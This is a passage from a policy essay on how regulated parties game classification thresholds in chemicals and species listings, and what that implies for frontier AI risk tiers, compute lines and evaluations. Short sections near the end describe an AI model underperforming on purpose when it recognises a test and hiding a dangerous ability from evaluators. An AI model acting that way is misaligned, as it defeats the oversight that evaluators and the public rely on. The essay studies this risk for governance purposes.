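The simple rules were easy to apply, but they would have treated a company that had lost its main customer like one that was dodging a study. A fairer rule requires investigating each case. ECHA still holds firm once it has sent a final decision, after which a company must supply the studies even if it cuts or stops production.

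### Dilution and replacement

Concentration cut-offs create the same temptation. A mixture with 0.11% of a Category 1 carcinogen needs a cancer warning, but one with 0.09% normally doesn't, although it contains more than four-fifths as much. It is hard to know how often suppliers dilute a product to avoid the warning, because the recipe doesn't show whether a chemist chose 0.09% for the label, the price or the performance.

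A low enough concentration limit makes it pointless to dilute a chemical to avoid regulation. ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH* sets a limit of 0.02% for bisphenol A in thermal paper, the kind used for till receipts, from January 2020. Bisphenol A was the developer in this paper, the chemical that makes the dye appear when the printer heats it. ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) reports that 1,810 tonnes of bisphenol A went into 136,125 tonnes of thermal paper sold in 2019. That is about 1.3%, or 66 times the limit. Manufacturers could hardly have diluted it to below 0.02% and still sold paper that printed.

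Many switched instead to bisphenol S, a close relative that the restriction didn't mention:

| Developer | Paper sold in the EU, 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 247,000 tonnes | 237,000 | 136,000 | 0 |
| Bisphenol S | 64,000 tonnes | 104,000 | 187,000 | 307,000 |
| Others | 115,000 tonnes | 150,000 | 154,000 | 199,000 |

In 2019 alone, the growth in bisphenol S paper equalled 82% of the fall in bisphenol A paper. The forecast that bisphenol S would reach 61% of the market assumed that it would replace three-quarters of the remaining bisphenol A paper.

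Whether this counts as gaming depends on how harmful bisphenol S is. The EU classifies bisphenol A as a chemical that may damage fertility, and has identified it as a hormone disruptor. *Bisphenol A in receipts are being replaced with its equally harmful cousin* (2018), by the campaign group ChemSec, describes bisphenol S as just as harmful. If that is right, the switch made receipts no safer. But manufacturers didn't need a bad motive to switch, because the restriction left the easiest replacement legal. The French authorities who proposed the restriction had listed the alternatives in advance.

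Switzerland banned both chemicals from thermal paper in 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* compares papers collected before and after:

| | 2013–14 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Bisphenol S | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| Both together | 85.3% | 29.9% |

The wider ban cut the combined share by about two-thirds. It was far from watertight, since 19.1% of the papers still contained bisphenol S in 2021, when it was illegal. Still, the most common developer in Swiss paper is now Pergafast 201, which Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Survey and risk assessment of developers in thermal paper* (2019) lists as phenol-free. (This describes its structure and doesn't prove that it is safe.)

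The Danish list also includes three other bisphenols that manufacturers use as developers, so even a ban on two named chemicals leaves similar ones available. Restricting the whole group would cover them, and ECHA has begun assessing bisphenols together. A group restriction will sometimes include a harmless chemical. Regulators can reduce this problem by letting a company take its chemical out of the group once it has good data, which also gives the company a reason to produce the data.

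### Leaving things out of the file

Leaving a study out is often cheaper than getting into a lower band. A German screening cited in the Commission's report covered 1,932 registration files for substances above 1,000 tonnes and found 58% non-compliant, usually on one or two points. *REACH Compliance* (2020), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, examined individual entries within files. On average, 45% were compliant, 24% were not, and 31% were too complex to settle.

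A company may leave a gap without meaning to conceal anything, because it misunderstood the rules or relied on a comparison with a similar chemical that the reviewer didn't accept. But gaps save money. In the 2013 round of registrations, companies spent an average of about €34,000 per substance on testing and information, a quarter of the forecast. The Commission's researchers considered whether more data already existed than expected or companies had left out required studies, and had evidence only for the second explanation.

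ECHA's inspections usually get the missing data in the end, but that is different from deterring companies from leaving them out. Suppose a set of studies costs €60,000 and ECHA ever checks one file in four. If the only consequence of being caught is having to do the studies after all, leaving them out has an expected cost of €15,000. A fine would have to exceed €180,000 to make honesty cheaper:

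0.25 × (€60,000 + €180,000) = €60,000

Checking every file would also work, and would make fines unnecessary. Checking them all is much more practical for a few dozen frontier models than for tens of thousands of chemical files.

### Pressure on species listings

The best-documented case of political pressure concerns the US list of protected species. Julie MacDonald, a senior political appointee at the Department of the Interior, oversaw the Fish and Wildlife Service. *Washington Watchdogs* reports that the department's inspector general examined 20 questionable decisions and found that she was involved in at least 13. Investigators had already found that she had tampered with scientific evidence and given internal documents to oil-industry lobbyists. She resigned in 2007, and the department reversed seven rulings that had denied species more protection, according to Lawrence Journal-World's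 *Endangered species rulings tainted*.

GAO's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2008) notes that the Service was already supposed to base key decisions on the best available science. That requirement wasn't enough to prevent gaming. MacDonald was exposed by an investigator from outside the Service who had the power to question staff and obtain records. By contrast, ECHA had only one year's production figures when it suspected BASF.

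The Red List has faced commercial pressure over the long-tailed macaque, a monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines. IUCN moved it from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2022. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), a US lobby group, petitioned against the change. NABR (2024) is open about its interest, noting that the listing may influence policy on a species medical research depends on. Two NABR board members work for companies that have bought these monkeys, according to Mongabay's *IUCN upholds long-tailed macaque's endangered status after complaint* (2025).

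The lobby group was right about several things. The assessors had measured the decline in one Cambodian reserve by comparing the first and last points of an uneven series, which gave a 50% fall in ten years. In the ruling, IUCN (2024) fitted a curve to all the points and found a fall of just under 30%. The assessors had also used a generation length of about 14 years. The petitioners wanted 9, and the committee settled on 10.

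The corrections didn't change the category, and a rough calculation shows why. If the monkeys decline by 30% every ten years, the fall over three generations is:

| Generation length | Three generations | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years (assessors) | 42 years | 78% |
| 10 years (committee) | 30 years | 66% |
| 9 years (petitioners) | 27 years | 62% |

All three are above the 50% threshold for Endangered. The petitioners also relied on the original study, which called this population "stable". The study used that word for any trend on which fewer than 95% of its statistical reruns agreed, and 71% of the reruns showed a decline. The committee replied that the Red List doesn't require 95% certainty, a stricter test under which the same monkey population would not have counted as declining.

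The committee found the evidence for Endangered adequate but criticised the assessment, which used words like "insidious" and "ominous". It ordered a new one within eight months, and the old category would have returned if the assessors had not produced it in time. They had to include evidence against their conclusion and state the range of plausible categories. The new assessment, published in October 2025, estimated a population decline of 50–70% over three decades, and the macaque stayed Endangered.

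The documented criteria and public data let a hostile reader find real mistakes, and they gave the committee a reason to ignore how much money was at stake. It is less clear that the assessors had no stake in the result. NABR, the lobby group, had asked for scientists with no advocacy role for the species, but a researcher who co-wrote the 2022 assessment also co-wrote the new one. IUCN investigated and found no breach of its conflict-of-interest policy. People who know a monkey species well enough to assess it often want to save it, which is a good reason to have a separate committee hear the appeal.

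Pressure may have worked better on the US government, which declined to protect the macaque under its own law. Mongabay reports that many people attribute this to lobbying, but that is a suspicion, whereas an investigation found that MacDonald had interfered.

### Keeping a model under a compute line

A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the European threshold of 10^25. As with dichlorohexane, though, the number alone wouldn't prove a motive, because every training budget has to end somewhere.

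Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that the thresholds hardly register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three:

- **Fine-tuning:** further training on a narrower subject typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would still be under the European line after being taught laboratory protocols.
- **Distillation:** a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and gets similar abilities for much less compute.
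- **Inference:** the model does more computing each time it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or choosing the best of many attempts.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the legal regimes it compared attaches duties to inference. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, so only the first model would exceed it.

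Developers could use these three methods to evade the compute thresholds, but they also have ordinary commercial reasons to use them and would do so even if no law mentioned compute. The thresholds can therefore become a poor guide to danger without anyone trying to evade them.

There are several proposals for closing the gaps. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests estimating capability from both kinds of compute together:

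score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training and a hundred times the computing per answer gets the same score. That fits the example above, but the developer can't know the computing per answer when it trains the model, because whoever runs the model decides that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which would ban training above 10^24 operations and set a separate limit of 10^23 for training after the main run. A separate limit would catch a long second phase of training, but not a brief one on virology.

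California's law has two rules against splitting. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, and it adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, so a company can't lower its total by moving its models into a subsidiary. The law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to judge whether these rules work.

### Convenient tests and small version numbers

A developer can lower a model's reported score by choosing which test results to publish, even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a model's true score is 50%, the threshold is 45%, and each test of the skill has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. With one test, the model will probably score above the threshold, but if the developer runs five and publishes only the lowest score, the expected result is about 41%.

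Developers choose their own tests and sometimes leave out whole areas. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own on Claude Opus 4. It would be much more serious if a developer ran a test, disliked the result and hid it. Readers can't tell from a system card whether this happened, because a hidden test and a test that was never run are both missing from the card.

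Developers do test less when they present a model as a minor update. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. This doesn't show that any developer has chosen a modest name to avoid testing, but names are easy to change, and a rule that depended on them would give developers a reason to do so.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, worried about the thresholds themselves. If nobody has justified the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe, a company could argue for a higher number and so keep its system in a lower tier. In the clearest change to such a number so far, OpenAI instead lowered its minimum in its document for regulators.

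### Would blurring the thresholds help?

If a sharp threshold tempts people to nudge a score across it, a less precise one might remove the temptation. Suppose a model needs €20 million of extra safeguards if it raises novices' scores by at least 10 points in a laboratory trial. A developer that nudges the result from 10.1 to 9.9 saves the full €20 million.

Now suppose a regulator picks the threshold at random between 8 and 12 points after the trial. The same shave reduces the chance of landing in the higher tier from 52.5% to 47.5%, saving only €1 million on average. Random thresholds therefore deter small manipulations, but if the regulator draws a new one for each model, two models with identical gains of 10 points will end up in different tiers half the time.

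The regulator could draw one secret threshold and use it for everyone. That would be consistent, but outsiders couldn't check whether the regulator had applied it properly. A secret threshold also can't work where developers write their own, because they would know it.

Vague wording is worse than either, because the public can't tell where the line is, while the developer interpreting the wording can. Hayward and colleagues think missing numbers in the Red List's guidelines are the root cause of both deliberate bias and honest inconsistency.

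Smaller steps would do more good. If the regulator spread the €20 million of safeguards over four published thresholds, lowering a score to just below one of them would save about €5 million, and identical models would still get identical treatment. This works only for safeguards that are useful when partly in place. A developer can add filters gradually, but partial security against theft is of little use.

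It also makes sense to publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret. The developer then knows what standard its model has to meet, but can't train the model on the answers or pick the questions the model does badly on.

### Which defences fit model tiers?

| Form of gaming | Defence | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Training just under a compute line | Count later training and affiliated companies, and let a cheap capability test trigger the same duties | Users can add computing power after release |
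| Choosing the test | Register every test in advance, publish every run, and let outsiders choose some hidden questions | Informal trials before registration |
| Withholding results | Inspect internal records at every release, with fines larger than the savings | Inspectors need access and expertise |
| Calling a new model an update | Compare it with the last fully tested version, and keep the old tier until tests justify another | A new family of models has no predecessor |
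| Replacing a model with a close relative | Start distilled and fine-tuned versions in the original's tier | Copies that other companies make in secret |
| Pressing the classifier | Publish criteria and reasons, and have people without a stake hear appeals | A government can lean on its own evaluators |

The rule should state from the start that the developer must show a change wasn't gaming. ECHA had to prove abuse afterwards, with very little access to the company's reasons. Kasirzadeh suggests going further and linking a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. That would give developers a reason to look hard for dangers in their own models, provided that someone else can find out when a classification is wrong.

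Some forms of gaming have no good defence yet. Kasirzadeh points out that several models could each stay below a threshold but be dangerous together. One model might plan an attack and another, perhaps from a different company, might write the code. A tier assigned to each model separately can't capture this combined risk. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 50 models make 1,225 pairs.

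Models can also underperform when they recognise a test, a problem for which chemical and species rules offer no precedent.

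## Would the borrowed rules work on an AI model?

Each borrowed rule seems reasonable by itself, but a developer would have to apply them all at once. An imaginary model called Larch shows how they combine. All the figures for Larch are illustrative, including the thresholds.

### Nine months of one model

In March, Larch's developer runs three biological tests that it registered in advance. The plausible range for each result covers the test's own error and an allowance for better tools, based on how much older models improved when retested. The risk tolerance is fixed at 0.2, so the figure a fifth of the way down from the worst end of the range sets the tier for each test. Larch gets the highest tier it reaches on any test.

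| Test | Tier 2 threshold | Best estimate | Plausible range | Figure used | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' gain in a laboratory trial | 10 points | 7 | 1–15 | 12.2 | 2 |
| Failed experiments corrected | 40% | 34% | 28–42% | 39.2% | 1 |
| Share of a procedure completed alone | 25% | 12% | 8–20% | 17.6% | 1 |

The laboratory trial puts Larch in Tier 2, and the developer publishes the result as "Tier 2, range 1–2, not ruled out". Nobody has tested whether Larch can help with chemical weapons, so that area gets the label "not assessed" and the Tier 2 safeguards, which are the default for a model of Larch's general ability.

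Because two tiers are plausible for biology, the outside assessor calls in two others, and all three choose a tier before they talk. The first accepts the range of 1–15 points and chooses Tier 2. The second thinks older models improved so much only because they started out weak, and lowers the top of the range to 11. That gives 11 − 0.2 × 10 = 9 points, which is Tier 1. The third agrees with the first, and two votes are enough for Tier 2.

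In September the developer releases an update that scores lower on all three tests. The laboratory trial now has a best estimate of 4 points and a range of 0–9, so the figure used is 7.2, but Larch keeps its tier until outside testers repeat the full evaluation. They confirm the lower scores in December.

| Step | Borrowed rules | Best-estimate rule |
|---|---|---|
| March: biological tests | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
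| March: chemical weapons | Not assessed, Tier 2 safeguards | No tier |
| April: assessors vote | Tier 2, by two to one | Tier 1, unanimously |
| September: update scores lower | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| December: outsiders confirm | Tier 1 for biology, Tier 2 safeguards for chemistry | Tier 1 for biology, no tier for chemistry |

The two rules give different results for biology for nine months, mostly because of the risk tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.40, the lowest value IUCN suggests for species, the figure for the laboratory trial would have been 9.4 points and Larch would have started in Tier 1. No experiment can show whether 0.2 or 0.40 is right.

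The borrowed rules also caused the disagreement between the assessors. All three had a best estimate of about 7 points, so they would have agreed under a rule based on best estimates. Assessors can disagree much more about the end of a range than about its middle, which makes a cautious rule harder to apply consistently.

The default for chemical weapons has little effect until December, because the biological result requires much the same protections until then. Once Larch drops to Tier 1 for biology, the lack of chemical weapons testing is the only reason for the safeguards, so the developer then has a strong incentive to run the missing tests.

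Whether the extra caution was worth the money depends on how likely a catastrophe was. Suppose the Tier 2 safeguards cost €2 million a month, or €18 million in all, and there was a 20% chance that Larch really was over the threshold. Safeguards that worked perfectly would pay for themselves if an unprotected Tier 2 model caused an expected €90 million of harm in that time (18 ÷ 0.2). If the chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be €100 million and the safeguards would be just worth having, but if it was 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be €10 million and they would be a waste of money. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart for a real model.

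### Can rules move between fields?

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) criticizes AI developers for working out their practices in isolation, but warns against copying industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power. It recommends learning from finance about fast-moving risks and from cybersecurity about risks that involve an adversary.

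Chemical hazard labels are for people who want to avoid being poisoned, but some people who read an AI model's risk tier may want the dangerous capability. A published rating of "Tier 2 for biological weapons" could help a thief decide which model to steal. Hiding the tier would achieve little, though, since a thief could probably guess from ordinary benchmarks which models are the most capable.

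Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, accept that no other sector resembles AI in all its main features. They compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and look for practices that these sectors share. They also note that safety rules tend to be introduced late. The United States passed its dam safety law in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

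Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that AI is harder to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies aren't closely similar, and that we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

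That is true, but almost any analogy would meet this standard. A stricter test is to ask, for each difference between the fields, which rules depend on it.

### A model's abilities change

The toxicity of pure methanol doesn't change from year to year, but Larch could become more dangerous without retraining if someone gave it better tools or found a better prompt. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

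A fixed test protocol may go out of date faster for AI models than for species. IUCN can use the same 2 km grid for years, but a protocol that fixes a model's tools may within months understate what users can do with the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, therefore focuses on whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, instead of bare models. A tier would need an expiry date, after which the developer would have to retest the system with current tools.

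Retesting every old model would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models that used similar amounts of data and computing power, then retesting one from each group with the best new techniques. They note that nobody has established whether models in such a group improve together.

The rule for raising a tier immediately is more important for AI models, because a released model can cross a threshold at any time. The rule that an updated model keeps its old tier until tests justify another would also work.

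### There are only a few models

Fixed numerical rules are most useful when thousands of people have to make the same kind of decision. Volunteers do most of the assessments for the Red List, which covers more than 175,000 species. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found twelve companies that had frameworks to assess after the Seoul summit. With a few dozen models, reviewers have time to read a full argument about each one.

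Other industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and reports growing interest in using safety cases for frontier AI. A good safety case for Larch could show why the second assessor's lower range was right, which a fixed formula can't do.

The small number of models weakens the case for mechanical rules, such as taking the highest test result regardless of the others. It also rules out most statistical checks. If two of ten Tier 2 models turn out to be harmless, that reveals very little about the threshold.

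But safety cases have a weakness that published thresholds help to limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. A developer about to launch a product has an even stronger temptation to favor evidence of safety, and a threshold set in advance gives reviewers a standard to hold the developer to.

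Panels of assessors and inspections of every file become easier with fewer models to check.

### AI has no record of catastrophes

Researchers have tested the Red List criteria on extinct species, and toxicologists have measured lethal doses in animals, but nobody can test an AI tier against past AI catastrophes. This makes the AI thresholds harder to justify, because there is no way to show that Larch's should be ten points instead of five or twenty.

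Rules for keeping honest records don't have this problem. A "not assessed" label, a reason code for each change, and results under both the old and new thresholds would be useful even if nobody knew where the danger began.

Smaller incidents could partly make up for the lack of disasters to study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how industries such as aviation try to prevent accidents by learning from near misses. The British hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations would be a good incident to study this way. In cybersecurity, Caputo and colleagues expect minor harms to appear before major ones, because models will be able to exploit easy flaws in weak systems first.

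The evidence may get harder to collect, though. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI, there will also be fewer attacks made without it to use for comparison. Anyone who wants a baseline from real attacks should probably start collecting it soon.

### A model can react to a test

The rules for lowering a tier would be much less reliable if a model deliberately underperformed in tests, a problem that doesn't arise when counting frogs to assess their extinction risk.

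Suppose there is a 10% chance that the updated Larch hides a dangerous ability in every test. Otherwise, each full evaluation has an independent 20% chance of missing it. The chance that two evaluations both miss it is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2² = 13.6%

Without the hiding, the chance would be 4%. Even a hundred evaluations couldn't bring it below 10%, because repeating them doesn't help if the model hides its ability from all of them. The second team would need a different kind of evidence, such as how quickly a copy of Larch improves when trained to do the dangerous task.

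The "below threshold" label has the same weakness. The rules for raising a tier are more reliable, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one.

### Safeguards reduce a model's risk

If a model's tier is assigned without considering safeguards, as a chemical's hazard category is, we can't tell from it whether the model is safe to release. Larch, for example, would be in Tier 2 whether it had a good filter or none.

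Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, deal with this by pairing two thresholds. When a model reaches a certain capability, its safeguards must reach a certain measured strength, or development stops. The pair comes from a limit on the acceptable risk. In a very simple version:

extra successful attacks a year = attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × added chance of success

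Suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year, Larch adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and the limit is 0.01 extra successes a year. Then at most 0.5% of the attempts can get past the safeguards (0.01 ÷ (20 × 0.1)). If the next model adds 20 points, that share falls to 0.25%. Once someone has set the acceptable risk and measured the capability, they can calculate how strong the safeguards must be.

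This approach keeps the chemical rule for setting the tier and measures the safeguards separately. It works only if the safeguards stay in place. Caputo and colleagues warn that attackers can currently remove or bypass them, so some very capable models might be too dangerous to release whatever safeguards their developers add.

### A limit on risk, as in aviation and nuclear power

The pairing depends on that limit of 0.01, and the idea of a numerical limit comes from other industries. Aviation and nuclear regulators start by deciding how often an accident may happen, then make companies show that their designs meet the limit. The US aviation regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by severity and gives each category a permitted probability:

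| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Aviation therefore still has categories, but each has an explicit limit on risk, unlike "Endangered" or "Tier 2". Campos and colleagues calculate that the limit for catastrophic failures allows about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

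According to Behrens and Özcan, American nuclear operators must keep the annual chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A hundred reactors at the first limit would average one damaged core a century.

Koessler and colleagues describe a British version with two limits. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer of an AI model just below a tier's threshold has no such obligation, so the tier gives them no reason to reduce the model's risk further.

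There is a good case for using risk limits for AI. Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would make risks in different areas comparable. Without one, a developer could unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, even though it calls both thresholds "High". A limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper safeguards and forces them to decide how much risk is acceptable before they see an estimate of the risk.

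Tiers also can't be added together the way numerical risks can. If the risks are independent, ten models that each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The public is exposed to every company's models at once, so the total matters more than any one model's tier.

### Are the numbers good enough?

For many AI harms, we can't yet set numerical limits from experience, as aviation did. According to FAA guidance from 1988, aviation's numerical criteria came from historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents.

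The nuclear industry had a harder problem because serious accidents were so rare. Touzet and colleagues describe how analysts in 1975 estimated the risk by mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. They could then estimate the probability of each step from component tests, past failures and expert judgment. The method gained support after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which involved the kind of interacting failures it was designed to capture.

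This is harder to do for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. Jackson and colleagues add that nuclear and aviation engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but that no such list exists for a general-purpose model in an open environment.

Analysts can still break an attack into steps and ask experts about each one, but small uncertainties multiply. Suppose a biological attack has five steps, and experts put the chance of completing each at between 10% and 50%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is somewhere between:

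0.1⁵ = 0.001% and 0.5⁵ = 3.1%

The top of the range is more than 3,000 times the bottom. If the limit were 0.01%, the range would include values both above and below it. The developer would need a risk tolerance to choose between the two sides, as it did to choose Larch's tier.

The steps probably aren't independent either. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. If each of five steps has a 30% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.24%. But if any group that can manage one step can manage them all, the chance is 30%, more than a hundred times higher. A company that wants to release its model could assume independence and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues worry about this incentive and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

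Decades of data haven't led regulators to agree on how much risk is acceptable, either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits in different industries and countries that range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

In aviation, the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. It doesn't think anyone can usefully estimate the probability of crew errors. It also accepts that some complex systems can't be tested exhaustively, and for those it looks at how carefully the manufacturer developed them.

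Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with pass-or-fail requirements. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. Aviation rules also don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

That last rule may be easier to borrow than the one-in-a-billion limit. A tester could switch off each of Larch's safeguards in turn and check whether the others still stopped a novice from getting a complete weapons protocol. The tester wouldn't need to estimate how many terrorists there are, and a failure would be hard to dismiss. But passing wouldn't prove that Larch was safe, because one clever prompt might defeat several safeguards together. Touzet and colleagues think firm guarantees will require AI systems whose behaviour developers can prove, which isn't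 possible with current models.

For harms that are hard to measure, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario and limiting its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This avoids quantifying the damage, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

For now, Koessler and colleagues seem right that such estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate that spans a factor of 3,000 is too wide to establish whether Larch belongs in Tier 2, but the developer can use it to see which of the five steps adds the most uncertainty, and therefore which test to run next.
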